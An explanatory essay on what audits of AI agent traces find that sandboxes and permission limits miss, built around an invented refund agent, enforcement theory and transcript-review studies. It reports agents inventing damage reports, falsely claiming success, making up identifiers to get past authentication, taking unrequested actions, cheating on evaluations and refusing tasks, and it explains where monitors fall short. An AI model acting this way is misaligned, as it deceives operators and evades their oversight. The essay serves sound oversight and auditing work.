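# What audits of AI agent behaviour discover that sandboxing and permission limits cannot

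## Limits on agents and reviews of agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a payment service. Operators control agents in two ways. Limits fix in advance what an agent can do, for example by confining it to a closed-off environment or capping its spending. Audits examine the records of what an agent did. Official guidance asks for both, but the case for auditing an agent that already has good limits depends on what an audit can find that the limits did not prevent.

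### Agents, runs and traces

An agent that misunderstands a request can delete data, alter records or send messages with the privileges of the person it works for, as Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*. A chatbot that misunderstands the same request only returns a poor answer. A vague instruction is enough to make an agent cause this kind of harm, even without an attacker. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then acts towards the goal over time, sometimes creating subtasks or further agents.

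The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into tool calls, executes them and feeds the results back to the model, which then chooses its next step. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the end. A trace, or transcript, is the stored record of a run and contains the instructions, the model's stated reasoning, the tool calls and their results. OpenAI's documentation page *Trace grading* defines a trace similarly, as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps.

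The trace of an agent's run can mislead a reviewer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace, which it calls the transcript, from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. A reviewer therefore needs to check the database as well as the trace.

### Limits

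A limit is a constraint that the operator sets in advance and that software outside the model enforces. An instruction to the agent such as "never refund more than $100" is not a limit in this sense, because it works only if the model complies.

Sandboxes and permissions are the two main kinds of limit on agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorts 39 papers by mechanism, with separate categories for isolation and access control. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a container or a virtual machine, meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. A permission is a rule about which tools, data or amounts an agent may use, and under what conditions. Most deployments need both, because an agent in a completely sealed sandbox could do little useful work. The operator therefore opens the sandbox at chosen points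 and uses permissions to limit what the agent can do there.

The usual rule for how much to permit is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Their second reason bears on audits, because when a privilege is misused, investigators have fewer programs to examine if fewer held it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the rule for agents, together with continuous monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions.

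A spending cap is a permission limit that can apply to each payment, each run or each day. These are different rules, and an operator who has set one has not set the others.

Human approval prompts are a kind of permission limit. The agent proposes an action, and the harness holds it until a person approves it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five foreign counterparts, recommends approval for any action "where the cost of error is high". Its examples, as Cybersecurity Dive quotes them, are system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the operator's network) and the deletion of critical records.

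Asking users to approve everything an agent does would be a poor policy. According to a review of 290 public misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, described by Rashidi, users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and answering constant requests for approval. Constant requests encourage users to "say OK to any question about security," which Butler Lampson (2009), a computer scientist at Microsoft, described as the most common user model of security.

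### Audits, and the monitors in between

An audit is a review, after the agent has acted, of its traces and of records from other systems, such as payments, server logs and complaints. The reviewer may be an engineer on the team that runs the agent, a finance or security department, an outside evaluator, or a second language model that sorts traces for a person to look at. The review may take place an hour or months after a run, and it can cover thousands of runs together. It is too late to stop the action, but an internal auditor may still be able to reverse a payment, close an account, withdraw a permission or take the agent out of service. An outside evaluator may only be able to report the findings.

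A runtime monitor checks a run while it is under way and can stop it or raise an alarm. It examines behaviour, as an audit does, and can prevent harm, as a limit does, but it has to work quickly and from only the part of the run that has happened so far. The monitor can be a person. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, describes systems that run autonomously while people observe and intervene when necessary, and it calls for logs that support their review.

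More often the monitor is a program. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Aegis, a gate that intercepts each of the agent's tool calls before execution, scans the arguments for signs of risk and compares the call with the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. These figures are good evidence that such a gate can be fast enough for practical use, but weak evidence about attacks outside the set, because the set is small and the paper is by Aegis's own developers.

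Aegis also writes a signed record of every call and decision, which an audit can use. Nian and colleagues argue that auditing is still necessary when a system blocks actions, because someone has to explain the blocked actions and the allowed ones still need a trace. They base this on what a reviewer can observe at each stage. Before deployment, a reviewer can inspect code and settings but no behaviour. During a run, a monitor has access to live actions, but only within its own boundary. Afterwards, an auditor can combine evidence from several systems but cannot recover details that nobody recorded at the time.

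### A refund agent and four failures

An online shop, for example, might use an agent for customer service. The agent is allowed to read orders, which the shop loads into the sandbox, and to issue refunds of up to $100. Its only network connection is to the payment service. Each conversation with a customer is one run.

The shop is invented, but its design is ordinary. A sample test from Anthropic for a support agent checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. The test uses the 100 maximum to grade a finished run, whereas the shop's refund tool enforces it by rejecting any larger amount, whatever the model has written.

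Four things go wrong at this shop.

- Before launch, the shop tries the agent on made-up orders, using credentials that should open only the payment service's test system. They also open the live system, and the test refunds pay out real money. The limit in place was the sandbox, with its rule that the agent could connect to the payment service and nowhere else.
- The agent justifies refunds with damage reports that it has made up. Its notes state that the goods arrived broken, although no customer wrote anything of the kind. The limit in place was the $100 cap, and each refund was below it.
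- One person collects 40 small refunds through many accounts, for a total that could approach $4,000. The same cap was in place. It applied to each refund separately, and the agent handled each request in a run of its own.
- The shop switches to an updated version of the model. Over the following weeks the agent grants refunds in a growing share of conversations, though the goods and the complaints are much as before. The cap, the access to orders and the network rule were all in place, exactly as they had been before the update.

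The person with many accounts is an example of a misuse pattern, a way of using an agent for harmful purposes that a reviewer can recognise across several runs or accounts. The climbing refund rate is an example of drift, a change over time in how an agent uses the same permissions.

### Relying on the record

Security researchers considered whether good records can make up for weak access controls long before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computer protection, including least privilege, and two more from physical security that they said "apply only imperfectly to computer systems". One of these two is compromise recording, the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but has to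 damage the cabinet, so the next user will notice. They objected that computers rarely offer this assurance, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo any other traces, including the stored record. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* argues that perfect defences cost too much and that security outside computing depends more on police than on locks. In 2009 Lampson accepted very permissive access control, provided that audits establish a chain of evidence and that someone can punish or undo the misbehaviour afterwards. *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) still calls for access control, but a coarser kind. The refund agent meets Lampson's conditions only in part. The shop can try to reverse a refund, but it cannot take back a leaked customer file. The threat of punishment may deter the person with many accounts, but it is much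 less clear that anything comparable deters a language model.

An audit depends on the quality of the record it examines. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. They say an audit should end in a verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), which gives the action, its context, the finding on policy, the responsible component, and the guarantee that protects the record. Each of these five parts depends on a separate condition. They argue only informally that the five conditions are sufficient, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit that measures all five on one deployed system. The conditions are still useful as a checklist, and they apply readily to the refund agent.

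The log must contain enough detail to reconstruct each action. If an entry records that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, nobody can reconstruct what happened. For a refund, the shop would need to log at least the order, the amount, the recipient and the stated reason.

The record must also cover the context, including retries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the text and then obtains human approval. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent tried to get round the policy. An auditor would likewise judge a $100 refund differently if the agent had first tried to pay $180.

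A policy must be checkable, meaning that an auditor can determine compliance from the record. The auditor may find that an action complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, an auditor cannot determine compliance from any number of other log entries. For example, a shop that requires approval for certain refunds but keeps no record of approvals cannot check its own rule. The framework covers only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against recorded fields, such as "no refund above $100". It does not cover whether a damage report is true, because an auditor needs evidence from outside the run to decide that.

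Responsibility must be traceable from the user through the agent to the tool and the outside service, including any human approval along the way. Logs tend to record the final step best. At the shop, the payment record might identify the refund tool but not the account that requested the refund or the model version that granted it.

Finally, the evidence must be intact. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter entries unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, cryptographic fingerprints link the entries in a hash chain, so changing one breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the operator's system. The other four conditions depend on this one, because an auditor who cannot rule out later changes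 to a log has no good reason to trust anything in it.

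## What a limit on actions can and cannot rule out

A limit on an agent's actions can fail to prevent harm either because no limit of that kind could have prevented it or because nobody wrote the right rule. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this distinction for ordinary programs, well before language models had access to payment tools.

### Rules about a single run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that monitor a system step by step and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls are examples. The shop's refund tool is similar, except that it rejects a refund above $100 and lets the run continue, while Schneider's mechanisms would end the run. He argued that the option to reject an action and continue does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

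Such a mechanism has to decide from the steps taken so far, without information about later steps or what the system would have done with other inputs. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet before such a mechanism can enforce it.

- The policy has to be a test that each execution passes or fails on its own. In symbols, a system with the set of executions Π satisfies the policy exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every execution σ in Π, where P̂ is the test.
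- Once an execution has failed the test, no further steps can make it pass.
- An execution that fails must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. A finite part of one execution is enough to prove that the rule was broken.

One of Schneider's examples prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The enforcing mechanism needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second at the first read, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send. The refund agent's $100 cap is simpler still, because the refund tool can apply it without any record of earlier actions. A rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before any refund would require storing one fact per run, whether the identity has been verified.

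A promise that every customer with a valid claim will eventually get a refund is not a safety property, because an unfinished run might still end with the refund. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken payment. Even a monitor that blocks every action except delivery cannot make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, but a monitor still could not enforce "a refund within 48 hours", because the deadline can pass even if the monitor halts the agent.

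*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes "edit automata", monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had gone through, then release them once the series is complete and valid, much as a database handles a transaction. It can therefore enforce some policies that are not safety properties. The shop, for instance, could ensure that every refund has a case report by holding each refund until the agent has filed one.

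The method fails for actions that depend on the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor cannot simulate sending it, wait for the reply and then take the email back. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the point to AI agents that make payments. A monitor that can hold back payments can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, but a gate that must immediately allow or block each payment cannot. A payment cannot be reversed once sent, and blocking it would also stop agents that were about to confirm.

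### Rules about many runs

Even an edit automaton handles one execution at a time, but some policies concern several executions together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) supplied the theory for these policies. It defines an ordinary property P as a set of acceptable executions, and a system with executions T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of executions, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. One of the paper's examples is a bound on the mean response time over all executions. Whether one slow execution is acceptable then depends on how fast the others were.

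A rule about refund rates also cannot be checked one conversation at a time. Suppose an agent has 100 conversations with each of two groups of customers, whose complaints are much alike, and grants 30 refunds in each group. It satisfies a rule that the two groups must have similar refund rates. If we delete 20 of the second group's refunded conversations, that group's rate falls to 10 in 80, or 12.5%, and the agent violates the rule, even though the remaining conversations are unchanged. If the rule tested each conversation separately, deleting some could never cause a violation. No single refund or refusal breaks the rule, so a gate that examines them one by one has no grounds to reject any of them.

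The shop can partly avoid the problem by redefining what counts as one execution, since Schneider's theory applies to anything from a single object to an entire system. If the shop treats its whole refund service as one long execution, a gate with counters can enforce a rule that the two rates never differ by more than 10 percentage points after the first 100 conversations in each group. But the gate can only block actions, so when the agent refuses too many refunds to one group, the shop is left with two poor options, halting the service or denying refunds to the other group as well.

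Counters do not help enforce a rule about what the agent would have done for a different customer. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) analyse such rules for AI agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but the times it offers must not depend on why the user is busy. It would break this rule if it offered Tuesday when a busy block was an ordinary meeting and Thursday when the same block was a confidential interview. The user is free at both times, so only a comparison of the two runs shows that the interview affected the answer.

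Under the rule that Pandey and colleagues formulate, two runs with the same declared purpose and the same authorised information must disclose the same things. Any single run satisfies this rule on its own, because it agrees with itself. A monitor that judges runs one at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore cannot detect any violation of the rule, whatever model it uses. Never flagging a compliant run is a strong condition, and a monitor that tolerates false alarms can catch some violations, but only by also flagging runs that are compliant on their own.

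Such rules can still be checked. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys methods for monitoring several executions together. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, so even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues show that an agent that leaks and one that does not can produce the same run, so an investigator needs many samples under different conditions.

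### Why harm gets past a limit

Harm gets past a limit on actions for four reasons: nobody foresaw it, the check that allows or blocks an action lacks the context or knowledge of the later outcome needed to judge it, the harm comes from many runs combined, or the limit isn't working as the operator believes. Only some of these cases would require a limit that is impossible to enforce.

The 40 small refunds got through because the shop had capped each refund but did not foresee that one person would open many accounts. A cumulative cap would have been easy to enforce. In Ray's similar rule for transfers, the gate allows a further transfer v to a recipient only when s + v ≤ c, where s is the amount the agent has already sent that recipient that day and c is the cap. If the shop had set a monthly cap of $300 per bank card, and all the refunds had gone to one card within a month, the gate would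 have rejected the fourth refund of $100. A count per customer account would have achieved nothing, since the person had many accounts. The difficulty was knowing that the shop needed a cumulative cap and what it should count. Research on limits offers little help with this. In the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, every enforcement mechanism assumes that whoever writes the policy is honest, and none deals with errors in writing it.

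The refund tool could not catch the invented damage reports because it checks only the amount, and each amount was acceptable. If the shop also passed the customer's messages to the tool, a check could reject a damage claim that no customer had made. It could not use those messages to reject a customer's own false claim. The evidence against that claim might be an intact vase in a returned parcel, which arrives after the shop has paid.

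Rashidi finds that much of the work he reviews does not address whether the user wants a particular action now. Access rules and lists of forbidden commands determine only whether an agent may take that type of action. He cites a benchmark in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a 0.0% rate of unrequested actions when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do and a 17.1% rate when the researchers removed that statement. The agent had permission for all of these actions, so stricter enforcement of its existing permissions would not have reduced the rate.

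Drift is the clearest case of harm spread across many runs. After the model update, the shop's agent grants a growing share of refund requests, but a refund from the sixth week may look exactly like one from the first. The shop could cap the weekly share of conversations that end in a refund, and this cap is enforceable if the whole service counts as one execution. But it would also block refunds to honest customers after the shop had sold a faulty batch of goods. To tell whether the agent is at fault, somebody has to find out why the rate rose. The 40 small refunds are another case of harm spread across runs, since none of them was suspicious by itself.

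The test refunds that paid out real money had a different cause. The shop wrongly believed that its test credentials opened only the payment service's test system. Schneider's approach assumes that the mechanism receives every relevant step and can stop the program, and that the program cannot tamper with it. The formal rule also has to cover everything its author meant it to cover. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Agent operators often write incomplete rules. Rashidi reports a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be circumvented, depending on the type of bypass.

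### What reviewers can tell before, during and after a run

If missing context and later outcomes are part of the problem, a reviewer with the finished trace should have an advantage over an earlier check. The benchmark *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) scores automated reviewers before, during and after a run. Before the run, the reviewer gets only the agent's declared configuration and must identify capabilities the task does not need. During the run, it gets the opening part of the trace and predicts whether the run will fail. Afterwards, it gets the whole trace and must determine whether the run failed or which step caused the failure.

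The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The runs include 376 from SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks; 660 from tau-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers; and 126 failed runs from Who&When, where people marked the decisive mistake. Zhao and colleagues tested 72 reviewers, including simple rules and eleven language models.

| Stage | Question | Records | Measure | Trivial baseline | Best score |
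|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which capabilities are unnecessary? | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Did the run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| After | Did the run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
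| After | Which step was decisive? | 126 failed runs | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.452 |

F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the probability that the reviewer ranks a random failed run as more suspect than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores during a run are averages over four points, from a quarter of the trace to all of it.

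The best reviewer before a run was a language model, but it did only moderately better than a rule that flags every capability as unnecessary. On the tau-bench conversations, which most resemble the refund agent's work, even the finished trace only weakly predicted whether the run had failed. The 0.850 for finished SWE-Gym runs is less reliable than it looks, because the method's results varied considerably with its random starting values. A more stable method reached 0.828.

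Every run in that test had failed, but the decisive step was still hard to locate. GPT-5.5, the best model in the main comparison, identified it in 45% of the 126 runs, and the best method without a language model did so in 21%. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. The models in the main comparison received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so missing text may explain some of the errors. Still, a shop that used one of these models to explain a bad refund could expect it to identify the wrong step about half the time.

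Zhao and colleagues give several warnings about their labels. In one of the six sources of configurations, the capability that the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first item and flagged the rest scored a perfect 1.000 without using any names or permissions. For another source, they counted a capability as unnecessary if the agent had not used it in one recorded run, though they acknowledge that the agent might need it in another. Two language models supplied the labels for 661 configurations, so a third model's score partly measures agreement between language models. The team also planted artificial faults in real runs but could not show that these faults met the team's own standard of validity, and did not treat the resulting scores as evidence.

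The good early-warning scores on SWE-Gym should be read with similar caution. Failed runs in that set tend to be shorter, and a method that used only run size scored 0.794 after a quarter of the trace. Because the benchmark cuts each trace at a quarter of its final length, the size of the excerpt reveals the length of the whole run, which a monitor in real use would not know.

The results at different stages measure different things, so the table cannot show how much better audits are than limits. Zhao and colleagues also fixed every question in advance, so their scores measure how well reviewers recognise failures already defined. The scores do not show how often a reviewer would notice a harm nobody had thought to look for.

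### Tighter limits

The failures at the shop could be blamed on loose limits, and in a sense a tight enough limit would have stopped them. For example, a refund agent that is barred from issuing any refunds cannot issue fraudulent ones. Schneider notes that a mechanism which enforces a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one it implies, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits no execution at all.

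A less extreme limit gives only partial protection and also hurts honest customers. With a cap of $20, the person with many accounts could collect at most $800 from 40 refunds, but the agent could no longer settle a legitimate claim for $60. The agent could also still invent damage reports for smaller amounts. The scheduling assistant would be restricted even more. A monitor can prevent the reasons for the user's busy times from affecting the assistant's offers by blocking every message once the assistant has read those reasons, but then the assistant cannot propose a meeting.

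Ray's analysis shows why a guarantee alone is a poor measure of a limit on actions. When a fallible judge decides which actions to block, its operator can calibrate it to miss no more than a chosen share of violations, under stated statistical assumptions. But a rule that blocks every action also meets this guarantee. The operator therefore also needs to know the share of compliant actions that the judge blocks, and has to decide how to trade off missed violations against wrongly blocked actions.

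Some tight limits make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small checks on an agent's tool calls and the state of its database. These checks could raise the share of benchmark tasks the agent completed, because they stopped silent errors it could not have recovered from. Schneider likewise saw value in application-specific rules, which can separate necessary from unnecessary actions better than general rules about files and networks. When the operator can describe a harm precisely, such as a refund without an order number, a strict rule is clearly the right choice. The argument for tightening is much weaker when the operator does not know which harm to expect, because the only option then is to cut permissions generally, which blocks useful work along with the unknown harm.

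Blocking an action can also change what an agent does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes agents in tau-bench tests that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. Ray concludes that records of an agent running without a gate may not predict how often it will cause harm, or how much useful work it will lose, once the gate is in place. An operator who tightens a limit therefore has to observe the agent again under the new limit.

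### Monitors with more context

A better objection is that a monitor can supply the context a simple cap lacks. The monitor can be a language model that reads the whole conversation. It can also use information-flow control, which labels sensitive data and tracks the labels through the agent's actions, to prevent the agent from, for example, sending a customer's address to a stranger.

These methods can catch many of the failures that limits on single actions miss. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction hidden in an email can steer an agent through a series of individually ordinary tool calls, and it tests rules that cover several steps of a run instead of one call at a time. Pandey and colleagues divide the failures that can arise from individually permitted actions into eight classes. By their analysis, a monitor with rich enough information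 about a single run could cover seven of them, six exactly and one with some false alarms. In their test of a live agent, the agent exceeded a user's consent through a combination of permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that took the combination into account eliminated the failure.

The remaining class can be detected only by comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models an example. The models almost always approved the actions when they judged each run separately, but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. Because the models were the same in both conditions, the additional evidence best explains the change. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitors that read transcripts: what they miss depends on the evidence available to them,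 not on their capability. Pandey and colleagues built their example to exhibit the problem, so it does not indicate how often such leaks occur in practice.

Information-flow control has the same limit. In the scheduling case, the assistant mentions only free slots, so no labelled data reaches the message and a system that tracks labels has nothing to detect. A stricter version also tracks how sensitive data influences the agent's choices, but Pandey and colleagues note that it would reject nearly every disclosure the agent made after reading something private, including harmless disclosures.

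There is a related limit on how much better judges can help. Ray shows that judges working from fixed information have a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions for each rate of missed violations. Combining judges that use the same information cannot lower this minimum, but adding information can. An operator whose judges are near the minimum should therefore look for more evidence, including from other runs. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs, though the theory does not rule out building one that does.

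Such a monitor would do part of an auditor's work while the agent is running. Its designer would have to decide beforehand what to compare, such as refund rates by region or payments by bank card, and could overlook the comparison that matters. Some of the evidence would also not exist yet. The shop learns whether the vase was broken when the warehouse opens the returned parcel, perhaps a week after the refund. It could hold every refund until then, as an edit automaton would, but honest customers would have to wait a week for their money.

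## How review finds unforeseen failures, and why a clean review proves little

Unlike the designer of a monitor, a person who reads finished traces can decide later what to compare, and may notice a kind of harm that nobody had considered. This is an important reason to audit an agent that already has good limits. A review can prove that a failure exists by finding a single bad run, but it cannot rule out failures that the reviewer did not see, even after thousands of good runs.

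### Detection and discovery

A failure type is a group of harmful or unwanted behaviours that share a cause and could share a remedy. Detection means finding a new instance of a failure type already on the reviewer's list, while discovery means finding a type that was not on the list.

Suppose the online shop knows that its refund agent sometimes pays out without checking the customer's identity. Searching last month's traces for more such cases is detection. When an employee notices an invented damage report for the first time, that is discovery. Once the shop adds such reports to its list, finding another one is detection.

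A list can catch failures nobody foresaw if its entries are broad enough. For example, the entry "the agent's notes contradict the conversation" covers invented damage reports even if nobody had thought of them. But broader entries also produce more false alarms and more disagreement about what counts as a match.

A reviewer can discover a failure only by seeing the bad run and recognising that something is wrong with it. Sampling and search tools help reviewers find bad runs. Recognising a failure depends on knowing what should have happened, and the trace often doesn't contain that information.

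### CAISI's transcript tool

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a tool to search its stored test runs for cheating. In CAISI's account of the work, Hamin and Edelman use "cheating" to mean solving a test in a way that defeats its purpose, such as by looking up the answer online. Language models do the first review because reading every transcript would have taken staff too long.

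CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the rubric given to each reviewer model. The rubric has a category for each kind of cheating that CAISI already expects on a given test, with examples of what to include and what to leave out. It also has an "other" category, so that the reviewer can report kinds of cheating CAISI did not expect. A separate flag marks cases in which the cheating led directly to a successful solution.

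The reviewer model receives the rubric, the trace and some background on the task. The background includes the run's original score and the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug.

Three different models review each trace. For every category that applies, each model returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool then combines the three sets of scores. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, so a case with scores of 9, 6 and 3 would be reported because its average is 6.

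People make the final check, and CAISI had them validate every case of successful cheating it reported. The message numbers make this quicker because a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious step in a very long trace.

Averaging the reviewer models' scores reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can also hide an unfamiliar failure, which may be noticed by only one model. If that model scores the case 10 and the other two score it 1, the average is 4 and the case drops out of the results. Cases where the reviewers disagree are therefore worth reading separately. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how its staff did this while developing the rubric. They looked for borderline cases on which the models disagreed and rewrote the unclear rules.

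CAISI also started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models, telling them, for instance, to flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff then sorted the flagged cases by hand and refined the rubric. False alarms were acceptable at this stage because staff could remove them later, but they might never have seen a behaviour that no model flagged.

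The instruction to flag any unexpected solution is especially useful for finding unforeseen failures, because the person writing it only has to describe success. This is harder with open-ended work. CAISI's tests came with official solutions, but an agent can plan a marketing campaign well in hundreds of ways, and a reviewer who flagged each departure from one model answer would flag nearly everything.

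The background information given to reviewer models mattered a great deal. They had trouble telling from a trace whether the agent had succeeded, until CAISI gave them the outcome. On hacking puzzles, they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, but became much more reliable once they had the official write-ups. Clearer rules in the agent's instructions also reduced false alarms.

The tool can still miss failures. CAISI warns that it may have missed cases, and Hamin and Edelman give their cheating rates as lower bounds. The rubric's "other" category is probably where the tool is most likely to miss them, because a model has to recognise unfamiliar behaviour as wrong without an example to compare it with.

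### Reading, counting and grouping

A rubric needs an initial list of failure types, and open-ended reading can supply one. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of 6,390 traces from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Staff first read a selection of failed runs from ten of the tasks and wrote down what stood out. One model seemed to refuse tasks often, and it typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers.

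Simple counts then confirmed the suspicion that reading the traces had raised. About 30% of this model's traces were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those traces were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone who saw only the success rates would have concluded that the model was bad at tasks it had never tried. Finally, AISI estimated how common the refusals and other oddities were by searching for keywords and having a language model look for particular statements.

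AISI acknowledges the weaknesses of this early study. The manual reviewers did not sample traces in a way that could put a statistical limit on how common a feature was, and the language model checked only a subset of the traces, using a fixed set of statements. The study is good evidence that reading traces can reveal a serious problem that does not show up in summary figures, but it gives no estimate of how many other problems remained in the traces that nobody read.

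Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) turned such experience into a general procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Staff of AISI, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions wrote the paper together. CAISI contributed practices from its search for cheating, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Under the procedure, researchers read the logs before running any automated check, and Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this step.

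Besides a random selection, they suggest reading runs of very different lengths, runs that ended in errors or came close to a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. At the shop, an employee might pick refunds that followed a single customer message, or conversations in which the refund tool rejected one amount and then accepted a smaller one.

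A simple word search may not be enough to find refusals. In the paper's worked example, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found some refusals but missed others that used none of these words, especially when the traces came from different generations of models. They therefore built a scanner, an automated check that in this case used a language model, with four grades from no refusal to persistent refusal. For such graded checks, Dubois and colleagues sometimes recommend adding an "other" category with a written explanation, for the same reason as CAISI.

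Clustering can extend the search to far more steps than anyone could read. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes such a system from the security company Rival. It converts each step of each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups steps with similar embeddings, and a language model reads a small sample of each group to name it. The operator doesn't need to specify any failure in advance. A reviewer at the shop might find that the group for damage claims is much larger than the number of complaints would explain.

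But the groups depend on how similar the texts are, and a harmful step can read much like a harmless one. An invented damage report would probably fall into the same group as genuine ones. In Taxi's simplest mode, each new step also joins the nearest existing group, so a new kind of behaviour gets an old label. Dar acknowledges that an old set of groups can force "a stale lens on new data". To keep discovering new kinds of behaviour, an operator would have to rebuild the groups from time to time and look at steps far from all of them.

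Summaries help when traces are too long to read in full. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns a trace into a navigable summary of the agent's activities, with links to the original passages. The links are essential for an audit because a summary can leave out the one step that mattered. A language model labels the trace using activity categories supplied by the user, so the labels alone are unlikely to reveal a type of activity that the user did not define.

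*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system that clusters traces and then gives them to a language model agent, together with a safety rule in ordinary language. The agent inspects promising groups, compares traces and proposes sets of traces that break the rule. On CyBench, a set of hacking tasks, Meerkat found nearly four times as many examples of cheating as previous audits. If those audits covered comparable runs, they missed about three quarters of the cases now known, and Meerkat may have missed others.

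### How many runs to review

Suppose that 6 of 141,006 runs are bad, the proportion in a real case in which a sandbox had failed to hold. A reviewer picks 1,000 of the runs at random and reads them without making a mistake. Each bad run has a chance of 1,000 in 141,006, or 0.7%, of being in the sample. The chance that at least one of the six is there is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. In 96 of 100 such reviews, a perfect reviewer would see nothing wrong.

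For a 95% chance of including at least one bad run, the reviewer would need about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. Real reviewers also fail to recognise some share of the failures in the records they review. If this miss rate is one in five, the number needed rises to about 69,300.

Even a reviewer who read all 141,006 runs with that miss rate would have only a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of finding all six bad ones, though they would almost certainly find at least one. If the six runs share a cause, finding one may be enough to discover the failure. But a company that wants to warn everybody affected needs to find all six, so it would have to search for the others once it knew what to look for.

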